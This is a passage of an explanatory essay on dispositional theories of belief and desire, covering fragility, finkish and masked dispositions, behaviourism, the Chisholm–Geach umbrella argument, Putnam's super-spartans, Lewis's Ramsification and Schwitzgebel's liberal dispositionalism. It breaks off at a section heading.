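# Beliefs and desires as dispositions, and what conduct can show about an agent's goals

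## What does it mean to call a belief or a desire a disposition?

On a dispositional account, to believe or desire something is to be ready to respond in certain ways when certain circumstances arise. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin will walk round the pond, call back a child who runs towards it, and feel alarm at the sight of a skater. Dispositionalists hold that the belief consists in this readiness. The account is appealing partly because people routinely attribute beliefs and desires to one another based on what others say and do, while knowing almost nothing about brains. But it is difficult to say which dispositions make up a given belief, and the notion of a disposition is itself less simple than it looks.

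### Attitudes, standing and occurrent

Beliefs and desires are among the mental states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. An attitude is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. For example, Pia may hope that it will rain while her neighbour fears that it will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides these attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones by their "direction of fit". A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the desirer wants it.

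When people say they want tea, they name an object and leave the proposition unstated, but there is usually a fact about what would satisfy them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. Most likely she wants to drink a cup soon, and owning a cup that she never drinks would not satisfy her.

A person who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is in France, although she isn't thinking about Paris. Philosophers call this a standing belief, and contrast it with the occurrent belief she has when she is actually thinking about where Paris is. The same contrast applies to things other than mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which is true while Corina sleeps, with "Corina is running a six-minute mile", which is not. Desires can also be standing or occurrent. A man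 may want new skates for three months and think of them only now and then. Someone can also have an occurrent desire without acting on it, such as a wish to stay in bed while already up and making breakfast.

The fact that people keep their beliefs while asleep does not by itself favour dispositionalism. A philosopher who thinks of memory as storage can say that the sleeper's belief is a stored record, and that thinking about Paris retrieves it. Dispositionalists say instead that the belief is the standing readiness. On a strict version of their view, the passing thought "Paris is in France" is only one way the belief shows itself, and is not a belief.

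### What fragility teaches

Fragility is the standard example of a disposition. A wine glass is fragile even if it sits untouched in a cupboard for fifty years. Whatever would prompt it to break, such as a blow, is called the stimulus, and the breaking is called the manifestation. An object can have a disposition even if neither ever occurs. This makes dispositions look odd beside properties such as size and shape, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) remarks, because two objects can have different dispositions even if they have behaved exactly alike so far.

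The glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together. Philosophers call this underlying property the categorical basis of the disposition. The same disposition can have different bases in different things. For example, a china cup and an old parchment are both fragile, but for different reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives brain states as the most plausible bases of attitudes. But people could tell fragile things from sturdy ones long before anyone had heard of molecules, and many dispositionalists think people can likewise recognize beliefs without knowing their underlying basis.

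A single stimulus and a single response do not capture even fragility. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, counts a disposition as single-track if one conditional of the form "if S happened to it, it would do R" characterises it adequately. The conditional must pass two tests. First, it must hold, interference aside, of everything that has the disposition. Second, every manifestation of the disposition must consist of R following S. "If a hammer hit it, it would break" may well be true of every fragile thing, but it fails the second test, because a glass that shatters when a soprano sings also manifests its fragility. Widening the stimulus to stress of any kind, including a change of temperature, makes the conditional fail the first test, because a perfectly fragile vase may survive a move to a warmer room.

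Fragility and irascibility are therefore multi-track dispositions, meaning that each has many stimuli. An irascible man may lose his temper when someone shouts at him or when someone politely asks him to wait. Vetter argues that more dispositions are multi-track than most philosophers suppose. Even "disposed to break if struck" covers blows of every possible force, each with its own conditional. If belief is a disposition, it is surely multi-track too, and no single sample of conduct can define it.

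### Finks, masks and a repair

Suppose that the stimulus and the response are settled. What is it to be disposed to give the one in answer to the other? The obvious reply is known as the simple conditional analysis:

*x is disposed to do R in S if and only if x would do R if S.*

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the view that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The word "would" matters because it covers things that are never put in those conditions. Rudolf Carnap had tried to use only the "if" of formal logic, and his rule for the word "soluble" left it undecided whether a sugar lump that never touches water is soluble.

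C. B. Martin published the standard counterexample in 1994. In it, a wire is live if and only if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. A dead wire is connected to a device that detects an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live. If a conductor touched this wire, current would flow, so the analysis classes the wire as live even though it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact, in which case the analysis classes a live wire as dead. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and philosophers now call a disposition "finkish" if it would disappear as soon as it was tested.

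Lewis (1997) pointed out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit breaker is already very nearly a fink of the reverse kind, so the example is less fanciful than it may seem. He also considered the objection that if the disposition takes even a moment to disappear, the response will come first. Often it will not, since cracks take time to spread and charge takes time to build up, and a disposition that goes away halfway through leaves the process unfinished. His own favourite case was a sorcerer who is fond of a certain fragile glass and stands ready to harden it the instant anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of the others from its production line, which are fragile, so it must be fragile too, although it would not break if struck.

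A glass in thick packing would also survive a blow, for a different reason. The glass is still fragile, but the packing blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breakage. Mark Johnston called such an obstacle a mask, and Alexander Bird called it an antidote, because an antidote saves the patient while leaving the poison as poisonous as before. The analysis can also count something as fragile when it isn't. Lewis borrowed from Daniel Nolan the story of a man who so hates styrofoam that he tears up any styrofoam dish he hears being knocked. A dish within his earshot would end up broken if someone struck it, but that doesn't make it fragile.

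For a theory of belief and desire, masks are the more important cases. Few people have a sorcerer watching over them, but a great deal of what anyone is ready to do never happens because something is in the way. (Whether a mask can lie inside the thing itself, as one desire might mask another, is a further question.)

Lewis proposed a repair that relies on a thing's intrinsic properties, which belong to it whatever its surroundings. A thing is disposed to give a certain response to a certain stimulus if it has an intrinsic property such that, if the stimulus came and the thing kept the property for long enough, the two would together cause the response. The property must also be all that the thing itself contributes, so half a basis that a fink would complete just in time does not count. This account classifies both wires correctly. The live wire on the reverse-cycle device has free electrons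 and would conduct if it kept its conducting structure, so it is disposed to conduct. The dead wire has no such structure, so it is not.

David Lewis insisted that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties because of cases such as Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very large brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt, but it is the brother who hurts them, so the dangerous disposition is the brother's.

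The repair does not deal with masks. A packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck, yet does not break. Lewis blamed a careless description of the stimulus. A poison, for example, should be described as killing those who swallow it without its antidote. He suspected that this description and talk of masks were just two ways of describing the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension in this reply. Lewis had relied on the principle that intrinsically identical things have the same dispositions, but the reply conflicts with it if a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck and its unpacked twin is. The description of the stimulus would also have to exclude padded hammers, watchful sorcerers and other interference, and the list has no obvious end.

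So philosophers generally add a clause such as "other things being equal" or "under standard conditions". Critics reply that the clause is empty. If it means only that nothing prevents the breaking, then the definition means that the glass would break unless it did not, which is also true of an anvil. Martin warned that we really want to hold the glass's dispositional character equal, which would make the definition circular. Holding its whole intrinsic character equal also fails, as Lewis noticed, because a glass that took a blow without bending or vibrating at all would not break.

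David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have tried to do without the clause. They propose that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which something strikes it. This allows some things to be more fragile than others, and a thing still counts as fragile if packing or enchantment would keep it from breaking in a few cases. But there are infinitely many possible cases, and it is far from clear how to measure a proportion of them.

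The "all else equal" clause is less of a problem than its critics suggest, at least for glasses. Nancy Cartwright has observed that respectable claims in physics often hold only when all else is equal, and for the glass we can give a useful but incomplete account of what "else" covers in terms of forces and materials. The test for any dispositional definition is whether its author can begin to fill in the clause without using the notion being defined.

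### Beer in the fridge

On the crudest dispositional definitions, to believe that p is to be disposed to act as if p were true, and to desire that p is to be disposed to bring it about that p.

Suppose Ines believes that there is beer in the fridge and wants a beer. On the first definition, her belief consists in such things as being ready to open the fridge rather than the cupboard to get one, to say yes if a guest asks whether there is any, and to leave beer off the shopping list. Her desire consists in being ready to get a beer in whatever way she can, whether from the fridge or, if that is empty, from the corner shop. Both can persist while she argues on the phone about a gas bill. If a locked kitchen door keeps her from the fridge, she still has the desire even though it doesn't manifest, just as the packed glass is still fragile even though it doesn't break.

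Her belief and her desire together explain why she walks to the kitchen. If she believed there was beer in the fridge but didn't want any, she would stay where she was this evening, and if she wanted beer but didn't believe there was any in the fridge, she might go to the shop. The walk alone doesn't show which belief and desire led to it, because a woman who had given up drinking and wanted to pour the beer down the sink would take the same steps. The two women differ in what they would do next and in what they would have done had the fridge been empty. A dispositional account is therefore about far more than the behaviour anyone observes.

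This definition of desire is too broad, since it implies that a person who stutters desires to stutter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers therefore prefer a refined version, on which to desire that p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about that p. This explains why Ines, who wants a beer, goes to the fridge when she thinks the beer is there and to the shop when she thinks it is not. It also defines desire partly in terms of belief.

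Dispositionalism has three main rivals, and they would describe Ines differently.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. On this view, Ines believes that there is beer in the fridge because she is in the kind of state that seeing bottles there typically causes and that, together with a desire for beer, leads her to the kitchen.

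Representationalists, of whom Jerry Fodor was the most influential, hold that having an attitude means having an inner representation that plays the right causal role. They would say that Ines believes there is beer in the fridge because she has a representation in her head that means this and that she can use in reasoning. They would say that she wants to drink one because another representation, of her doing so, directs her planning.

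Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that an agent has the attitudes that the best interpretation of its conduct attributes to it. On this view, Ines has this belief and this desire if attributing them to her, along with many other attitudes, makes the best sense of what she does and would do.

The borders between these positions are not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a dispositionalist can be seen, with some caveats, as a functionalist who defines a mental state only by its effects, not its causes. Dispositionalism differs more clearly from representationalism, and the same entry illustrates the difference with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He acts, and would act, in every way like someone who believes that tax returns are due on April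 15. Nobody knows what is inside his head, or whether he has a brain. A dispositionalist who looks only to behaviour can still be sure that Rudolfo believes returns are due then. A representationalist may take his conduct as good evidence of the belief, but must allow that examining the inside of his head could show he lacks it.

A dispositionalist has to say which dispositions make up a belief. The list for Ines's belief began with what she would do "when she goes for a beer", but whether she goes for one already depends on what she wants. She would say yes to the guest, provided that she did not mean to keep the beer for herself. For the glass, "other things being equal" covered physical conditions such as packing, but for Ines it covers mental states, such as an intention to keep a promise or a suspicion that the beer belongs to her flatmate. A reductive dispositionalist holds that all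 the relevant dispositions, exceptions included, can in principle be specified without mental terms, while a non-reductive dispositionalist allows mental terms in the list. It is unclear whether anyone can write out the list for even one belief without them.

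## Can belief and desire be defined in terms of behaviour alone?

Logical behaviourism is the thesis that statements about minds can be translated into statements about actual and possible behaviour. If it is true, someone could in principle write out the whole list for Ines's belief about the beer without using any mental terms. Almost no philosopher accepts it today. But its critics attacked several kinds of reduction, and an argument that defeats one may not defeat another.

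### What "reductive" can mean

In *Dispositionalism and Realism*, Bantegnie calls behaviourism a reductive kind of dispositionalism because behaviourists try to characterise mental states without using mental terms. This reduction is conceptual, meaning that it concerns the words used in an analysis.

Some philosophers hoped to define pains and beliefs in terms of behaviour, on the model of Russell's definition of numbers in terms of sets. As Putnam recounts in *Brains and Behaviour* (1968), Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell identified the number one with the set of all one-membered sets. This is not circular, because "one-membered" can be defined without a number word. A set is one-membered if something belongs to it and whatever belongs to it is that same thing. Putnam, who first presented his paper in 1961, remarked that logicians had carried out the reduction of arithmetic in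 detail, while nobody had carried out the reduction of mind to behaviour in even one way.

A different claim is that a mental state is identical with its physical basis, or consists of it. U. T. Place, who defended this view of consciousness in the 1950s, used the comparison "This table is an old packing case" (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*). The table may well be a packing case, but nobody could learn this by reflecting on the word "table". Similarly, someone can hold that Ines's belief is a state of her brain while doubting that anyone will ever define "belief" without mental terms.

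One can also accept conceptual reduction and reject the identity. A strict behaviourist would say that "Ines believes there is beer in the fridge" is a statement about what she would do and has nothing to do with her brain. Philosophers who agree on what "fragile" means still disagree about what fragility is. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, contrasts Stephen Mumford, who holds that a vase's fragility just is its molecular structure, with Elizabeth Prior, who holds that it is the further property of having some structure or other that would make the vase break.

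Finally, a philosopher might try to reduce attitudes to behaviour and conscious experience together. On such an account, to believe that the ice is thin is to be disposed to keep off it and to feel a chill at the sight of a skater. "Feel a chill" is a mental term, so this is only a partial reduction. But no word for a belief or a desire appears in it, and someone who thinks that nobody can describe experience in physical terms could still accept it. (Eric Schwitzgebel's liberal dispositionalism is more permissive again, since it also counts dispositions to pass from one mental state to another.)

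### Paul's toothache

Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel were logical positivists, members of a movement that flourished in Vienna and Berlin around 1930. They held that a statement about the world has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. "Bob wants an apple" has meaning, so by this standard it must be about something people can observe, not a private longing that nobody else could check. On the usual account of Carnap's view, which Owens gives, the statement means that Bob will accept an apple if offered one, will agree that he wants one, and so on.

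Carnap's example, from 1933, was "Mr. A is now excited". He claimed that this has the same content as a statement about the physical structure of Mr. A's body, especially his nervous system. That structure goes with a high pulse and fast breathing, and it disposes Mr. A to make agitated movements under certain stimuli and to give "vehement and factually unsatisfactory answers" to questions. Carnap compared this with calling a wooden support firm, which means that its structure lets it take a slight load without visible distortion and bend under a heavier one without breaking.

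Two years later Hempel did the same for "Paul has a toothache". The conditions that would verify it include Paul's words and gestures, but also his blood pressure, his digestion and processes in his central nervous system.

Hempel's translation fails as an account of what people mean by "toothache", since a child can complain of one without having heard of blood pressure. Many commentators have concluded that the translation was a bad one. Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, concludes instead that Hempel and Carnap did not use "translation" in our sense. Carnap called two sentences logically equivalent if each follows from the other by logic alone, and physically equivalent if the derivation also needs laws of nature. In a 1933 letter, he wrote that saying a man, N., has a visual image of a house is logically equivalent to saying "The organism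 of N. is in the state of house-imagining", but only physically equivalent to describing N.'s electrochemistry.

On this reading, Carnap's translations into physical language were forecasts about what physiologists would discover, and he admitted that the physiology of his day could not supply them. A statement is analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, and synthetic if its truth depends on how the world is. Crawford (2014), in *On the Logical Positivists' Philosophy of Psychology*, calls it "sheer legend" that the positivists took the links between mind and behaviour to be analytic.

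Crawford has good evidence for this. In 1938 Carnap wrote that "angry" probably could not be defined by outward symptoms, since a person with strong self-control might suppress them all. He still thought the term was "reducible", by which he meant something looser than definable, like his rule for "soluble", which left some cases undecided.

Carnap and Hempel were reductive, because they wanted to do without mental terms, but they did not try to define attitudes by behaviour alone. Carnap thought that experimenters could find the class of arm movements that count as beckoning and describe it in physical terms, but Crawford doubts that all beckonings have anything physical in common. There is even more reason to doubt this about getting a beer, which Ines might do by walking to the fridge, telephoning a shop or raising an eyebrow at a waiter.

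Some philosophers held something closer to the textbook thesis. C. A. Mace defended what he called analytical behaviourism, the view that everyday statements about a person's mind are, on analysis, about bodily acts, states and dispositions. However, the philosopher most often associated with this view is Gilbert Ryle.

### Ryle on thin ice

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) describes what it is to believe that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. The believer readily tells herself and others that it is thin, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. She is also prone to skate warily, to shudder, to warn other skaters, and "to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Ryle adds that she is disposed to have certain feelings.

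Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, defends the older view that Ryle was a behaviourist, though of a British kind that owed more to the philosophy of language than to experiments on rats. Place thinks philosophers of the time took for granted that people use language mainly to tell one another about their shared surroundings, and that they learn basic words by being shown instances. On these assumptions, nobody could teach a child a word for something purely private, so ordinary psychological words must serve mainly to describe and explain what people publicly say and do. Ryle predicted that readers would "harmlessly" stigmatise his book as behaviourist, which Place considers the closest Ryle came to accepting the label.

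Julia Tanney's *Gilbert Ryle*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a stronger version of this reading as the standard one. On that version, Ryle thought one could translate any statement about a mind, without loss of meaning, into statements about what the person would do in various circumstances. What the person would do includes actions such as paying a debt as well as muscle movements.

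Tanney thinks it is wrong to read Ryle as an analytic behaviourist, someone who holds that statements about the mind can be translated into statements about behaviour. For Ryle, what would bear out "Jones believes the earth is round" is an open-ended list of things that Jones might say, do, infer or imagine. Such a list can't serve as a translation because it has no end, and some items on it, such as imagining, need not involve any visible behaviour. Ryle also observed that we don't take back "John knows French" on finding that John can't follow a conversation when drunk or in a panic. We expect only that he will usually cope with ordinary French, which is a vague but useful description. Bantegnie also denies that Ryle was an analytic behaviourist, citing Crawford and Michael Kremer (2017).

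Crawford takes a position in between. He thinks that Ryle did analyse the meanings of mental words in terms of outward behaviour, but that Ryle described this behaviour in mental terms throughout. Ryle even agreed with Descartes that physics, chemistry and physiology cannot by themselves describe a person's "thinking, feeling and purposive doing".

The thin-ice passage counts against Crawford's claim that the behaviour was all outward, because it includes telling oneself something, drawing a conclusion and picturing a disaster, all of which a person can do with no outward sign. The outward items don't help a reductionist either, because describing them involves mental terms. A camera could record that someone skates slowly, but skating warily involves being alert to danger, and objecting to a statement requires understanding it. On Bantegnie's definition, Ryle was therefore not a reductive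 dispositionalist. Place can still be right that mental words are mainly for making sense of what people do in public, because this weaker claim allows what they do to be described in mental words.

### The umbrella

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each published an argument in 1957 that has persuaded most philosophers that conceptual reduction to behaviour is impossible. The usual example is about rain. Suppose a behaviourist proposes:

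*Bob believes that it is raining if and only if he is disposed to take an umbrella when he goes out.*

Bob, however, may enjoy getting wet. He hears the rain on the roof, believes that it is raining, and leaves his umbrella in the hall. The behaviourist must therefore add a condition:

*Bob believes that it is raining if and only if he is disposed to take an umbrella when he goes out, provided that he wants to stay dry.*

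"Wants" is a mental term, so the behaviourist owes a definition of it. The natural one has the same problem in reverse, because a man who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella only if he thinks he needs one:

*Bob wants to stay dry if and only if he is disposed to take an umbrella when he goes out, provided that he believes that it is raining.*

Each definition now uses the word the other was meant to explain. Owens considers a behaviourist who tries to avoid this circularity by defining the wish to get wet as a disposition to go out in the rain without an umbrella. On the resulting definition of belief, Bob believes it is raining if he is disposed to take an umbrella unless he is disposed not to, which is true of everybody, whatever the weather.

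Each disposition that the behaviourist adds to the definition of a belief depends on further attitudes. Belief is surely a multi-track disposition, so if Bob believes it is raining, he is disposed not only to take an umbrella but also to say "yes" if someone asks whether it is raining, and to put a bucket under the leak in the kitchen. But he will say "yes" only if he understands English and means to be honest, and he will fetch the bucket only if he cares about the floor. Putnam made a similar point about reports of pain. "John says he is in pain" may settle that he is in pain if John is sincere, but sincerity is not behaviour.

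Saying that Bob will take an umbrella "other things being equal" does not help either, because for him, as for Ines, the other things include his other desires and beliefs.

This argument shows that no belief has its own pattern of behaviour independent of the agent's desires and other beliefs. Beliefs may still be dispositions, and some dispositionalists have built this dependence into their definitions. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker proposed that believing that P consists in a readiness to do what would generally get one what one wants if P and one's other beliefs were true. Desiring that P consists in a readiness to do what would generally make P true if one's beliefs were true.

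These definitions handle Bob's case well. If he believes that it is raining, he takes the umbrella if he wants to stay dry and leaves it behind if he wants to get soaked. Either way, he does what would satisfy his desire if it were raining, so he counts as believing that it is. The definitions also allow for mistakes, since a man who carries an umbrella on a dry day is acting in a way that would keep him dry if his belief that it is raining were true.

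But suppose we know only that Bob is disposed to leave his umbrella at home. He may believe that the day is fine and want to stay dry, or believe that it is raining and want to get wet. Either pair fits both of Stalnaker's definitions. The definitions are like the equations x = 10 − y and y = 10 − x, which are the same equation written twice, so any two numbers that add up to ten satisfy them.

More facts about Bob's conduct would narrow the choice, but each would raise the question of what else he believes and wants. Stalnaker therefore added that what someone believes depends partly on what would cause the belief under favourable conditions, as well as on conduct. Bob has been standing at the window watching the rain, which counts in favour of his believing that it is raining, whatever he does with his umbrella.

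### Super-spartans

In his best-known argument on this question, Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does, but have trained themselves to suppress every wince, sob and clenched fist. If the subject comes up, they may admit to being in pain, in a pleasant and well-modulated voice.

A behaviourist could answer that their small children still scream. So Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born with the adults' ideals and never scream. He then imagines an "X-world" whose people don't even admit to having pains and pretend not to know the word. They still feel pain, and one of them may be privately thinking that he will cry out and disgrace his family if it goes on for another minute.

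If people could feel pain without ever showing it, Putnam argues, then the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about behaviour, not even about how people in pain normally behave. Pain makes people wince only in combination with their beliefs, desires and ideals. He compares pain to polio. When doctors discovered the virus that causes polio, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. They could not have said this if "polio" had meant the symptoms. Putnam argues that pain, too, is the normal cause of wincing and is not made up of its effects.

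Putnam accepts that nobody could tell from behaviour alone whether an X-worlder was in agony or really had no idea what pain is. A positivist might call the story empty for this reason, but Putnam replies that there are other ways to find out. Suppose scientists learned to decode brain waves into English sentences that matched what people were thinking, and the same code, applied to the X-worlders, yielded coherent complaints about pain. That would be good evidence that they felt pain, even though no X-worlder had confirmed it. Scientists are similarly confident that there is cadmium in the sun because of lines in the spectrum of sunlight, although none of them has tested a sample there.

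In a footnote Putnam extends the point from pains to attitudes. He writes that knowing a creature prefers A to B does not enable us to say how it would behave in any circumstances we could specify without mentioning its other preferences and beliefs. Chisholm and Geach made the same point, which does not depend on science-fiction examples.

Schwitzgebel, who is a dispositionalist about belief but not about pain, thinks the super-spartan example proves much less than people suppose. He imagines a planet with a single patch of water, which the inhabitants keep pure by using membranes and beams of radiation to stop anything from dissolving in it. Sugar cubes on that planet never dissolve, but they are still soluble. In the same way, the super-spartans still have a disposition to wince, but their determination masks it.

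This seems right as a defence of dispositions in general, but it does little for a behaviourist who wants a conceptual reduction. An engineer could describe the membranes and the beams without mentioning solubility. But an X-worlder's pain is masked by his wish to hide it and his belief that crying out would shame his family, and a behaviourist who mentions these has let mental terms back into the analysis. If she describes the events in his brain instead, she is no longer defining pain by behaviour. Schwitzgebel avoids this problem because he is happy to use mental terms and counts dispositions to think and feel, which the X-worlders have and constantly manifest in private.

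### Two unknowns at once

The umbrella argument relies on the assumption that the behaviourist must define either belief or desire first. In papers published in 1970 and 1972, David Lewis showed how to define both together. Philosophers call the method Ramsification, after Frank Ramsey, who had used a similar device for the terms of scientific theories.

One begins with a theory that uses the mental terms freely. Here is a very small one, with one belief and one desire:

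1. Rain that falls in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause her to believe that it is raining.
2. A recent soaking tends to cause her to want to stay dry.
3. If she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry, then when she leaves the house these two states together cause her to take an umbrella.
4. Neither state causes this without the other.

Next, one takes out the two mental terms and puts variables in their place. Let y₁ replace the belief and y₂ the desire, and write T(y₁, y₂) for the whole theory after the replacement. The result, known as the Ramsey sentence, is:

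*∃y₁ ∃y₂ T(y₁, y₂)*

In words, there are two states such that rain in front of the eyes tends to cause one, a recent soaking tends to cause the other, and the two together, but neither alone, cause a person leaving the house to take an umbrella. This sentence mentions rain, eyes, soakings and umbrellas, but no beliefs or desires.

If exactly one pair of states fits this description, believing that it is raining is defined as the state y₁ in that pair, and wanting to stay dry as the state y₂. Neither definition uses the word that the other defines, because both refer to the pair as a whole. Similarly, neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 gives the value of x by itself, but together they give x = 7.

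Lines 1 and 2 of the toy theory are essential. Without them, all that remains is that two states together cause umbrella-taking and that neither does so alone. This would still be true if the two states were swapped, so it cannot determine which is the belief and which is the desire. In this theory, they differ only in their causes. A richer theory might also separate them by their effects, since belief in rain combines with a concern for clean laundry to send people running to the washing line, and the wish to stay dry does not. In either case, the theory has to contain more than a single piece of behaviour.

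Lewis's real theory was meant to be the whole of common-sense psychology, with a variable for every mental state in it. The exceptions that ruined the behaviourist's definitions are then no longer a problem, because Bob's liking for rain and the super-spartan's code of honour are further states with variables of their own. A definition can mention as many such states as it needs, because Ramsification removes their names along with those of the other mental states.

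The method therefore preserves conceptual reduction but not behaviourism. Behaviourists wanted to speak only of what a person would do, whereas the Ramsey sentence asserts that there are states inside her that the world causes, that combine with one another, and that cause what she does. On Lewis's definitions, a state is the belief that it is raining because of its place in this network of causes, or its function, which is why philosophers usually call the result functionalism.

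Lewis defined each mental state as whatever occupies a particular causal role. He concluded that if physiologists find that a certain neural state occupies that role, then the mental state is that neural state. He thus combined conceptual reduction with an identity claim that depends on physiological findings.

Owens thinks functionalism is a risky way to understand ordinary talk about the mind, because the states it requires may not exist. Stephen Stich suggested in 1983 that a mind might keep "two sets of books", with one system controlling what people say and another controlling what else they do. Some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated seem to be like this. When such a patient sees a picture only on his left, he can draw it with his left hand while denying that he saw anything. No single state in him does everything that a belief about the picture should do.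 A functionalist can reply that a state needs to fit the role of a belief only roughly, as Lewis allowed. But a dispositionalist has less to explain here, since she can just describe what the patient is ready to draw and what he is ready to say.

### Stout's behaviourism

Rowland Stout is one of the few philosophers who still call themselves behaviourists. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, Stout (1991) argued that the most basic explanations of action refer to external reasons, and that explanations in terms of psychological states depend on these. For example, the rain itself gives Bob a reason to take an umbrella. On this account, an action results from a causal process that adapts what it produces to whatever is rational in the circumstances.

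In *The Inner Life of a Rational Agent* (2006), Stout applied this idea to mental states. Owens quotes his claim that behavioural dispositions are teleological, meaning that someone who has one is disposed to pursue whatever goal is right by some standard, and to pursue it in the right way. Such a standard yields rules, for example that if it will rain and you need to go out, you should take an umbrella. This rule refers to the rain and not to anyone's beliefs. On this account, Bob believes that it will rain if a mechanism in him makes him behave in accordance with such rules. His disposition is therefore tied to an end and not to any particular movement, so if someone has borrowed his umbrella, he will look for a raincoat.

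Stout has a good reply to the objection that no single way of behaving goes with each belief. He points out that "concave" describes a thing's shape even though concave things don't all have the same shape. In the same way, "believes that it will rain" can describe how someone is disposed to behave even though people with that belief behave in many different ways. Their overall way of behaving also depends on what they want, for example whether they want to stay dry or get wet.

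We can explain what all concave shapes have in common without using the word "concave": a straight line between two points of the shape can pass outside it. We lack a similar explanation of what all the ways of behaving that go with believing that it will rain have in common. The obvious answer is that each makes sense for someone who believes that it will rain, but this uses the notion we wanted to define. According to Owens, Stout accepts that a successful behaviourism will be non-reductive, so he keeps behaviour at the centre of his account but gives up conceptual reduction.

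Owens has two further objections. First, he doubts that a fact about what a set of rules recommends could help cause anything Bob does, when the sound of rain on the roof would explain his action just as well. Second, he describes two men who each back away from a venomous spider. One thinks the spider is dangerous. The other has a phobia, and says he is sure it's harmless but can't help being frightened. Owens argues that no set of rules about what it is right to do makes sense of the second man, and that we have to mention his fear. The example counts against the idea that rationality accounts for all the dispositions that matter, but it is a weaker argument against behaviourism itself, since the two men also differ in what they are disposed to say.

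### Which reductions fail

Chisholm and Geach's argument shows that beliefs and desires cannot be defined one at a time by the behaviour that goes with each. It does not depend on super-spartans or on any assumption about consciousness.

Beliefs and desires cannot be defined one at a time even if the definitions mention feelings as well as behaviour, although critics of behaviourism have sometimes hoped they could. Someone who believes that the ice is thin feels alarm at the sight of a skater if she wishes him well, but may feel a guilty thrill if she hates him. A person's dispositions to feel depend on what she wants just as much as her dispositions to act do.

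Imaginary cases do not refute the claim that each belief is identical with some state of the brain, because that claim is not a definition. They also cannot refute Carnap's programme, which depends on a forecast about what physiologists will discover, though Crawford's doubt about beckoning gives some reason to think that the forecast was too hopeful.

The argument also doesn't rule out that a person's behavioural dispositions together fix all her beliefs and desires. If they do, two people could not differ in what they believe or want without differing somewhere in what they would do. Pain is a harder case for this view, because a perfect actor might be disposed to behave in every way as if he were in pain and feel nothing. Even if the view is true of beliefs and desires, it doesn't explain what it is to believe that the ice is thin, as opposed to having some whole set of attitudes that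 includes this belief.

Lewis's method defines belief and desire without mental terms, but only by assuming that some inner states play the right causal roles. Dispositionalists who want to avoid that assumption have not yet found a way to keep mental terms out of the definition.

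## What does a dispositional account say if it is not reductive?

A dispositionalist who cannot define beliefs and desires without mental terms can include those terms in her definitions. She can say, for example, that someone who believes the ice is thin is disposed to conclude that it would not support a dog. Eric Schwitzgebel has developed this option, which he calls liberal dispositionalism, in a series of papers. But to conclude something is to form a belief, so the account may seem to use the notion it is supposed to explain.

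### Three kinds of disposition

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, sorts the dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge into three kinds. If Ines has this belief, her behavioural dispositions include being ready to say that there is beer and to offer some to a thirsty guest. Her phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as saying silently to herself "there's beer in the fridge", or feeling surprise if she opens the door and finds none. Her cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter mental states that involve more than a feeling. For example, she is disposed to conclude that there is something in the fridge. Some dispositions combine these kinds, such as a disposition to search anxiously behind the milk if the beer seems to have run out.

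Earlier dispositionalists either left experience out or mentioned it apologetically, usually promising to analyse it away later. Schwitzgebel gives it the same standing as behaviour, which helps him account for creatures that never show what they believe. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them. A behaviourist has to deny that they believe anything, but a liberal dispositionalist can say that they have the right phenomenal and cognitive dispositions, and that their inability to act excuses the lack of behaviour.

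Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extends the dispositional account from belief to all attitudes. To love baseball is to enjoy games, make room for them in one's plans, relish the start of the season and care how certain games turn out. He contrasts his view with intellectualism, which identifies a person's attitudes with what she would sincerely endorse. Intellectualism could let a man who treats women as stupid, but sincerely tells himself that they are men's equals, take comfort in having egalitarian beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks words as important as "believe" and "value" should refer to the broad pattern of how someone lives.

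### Matching a stereotype

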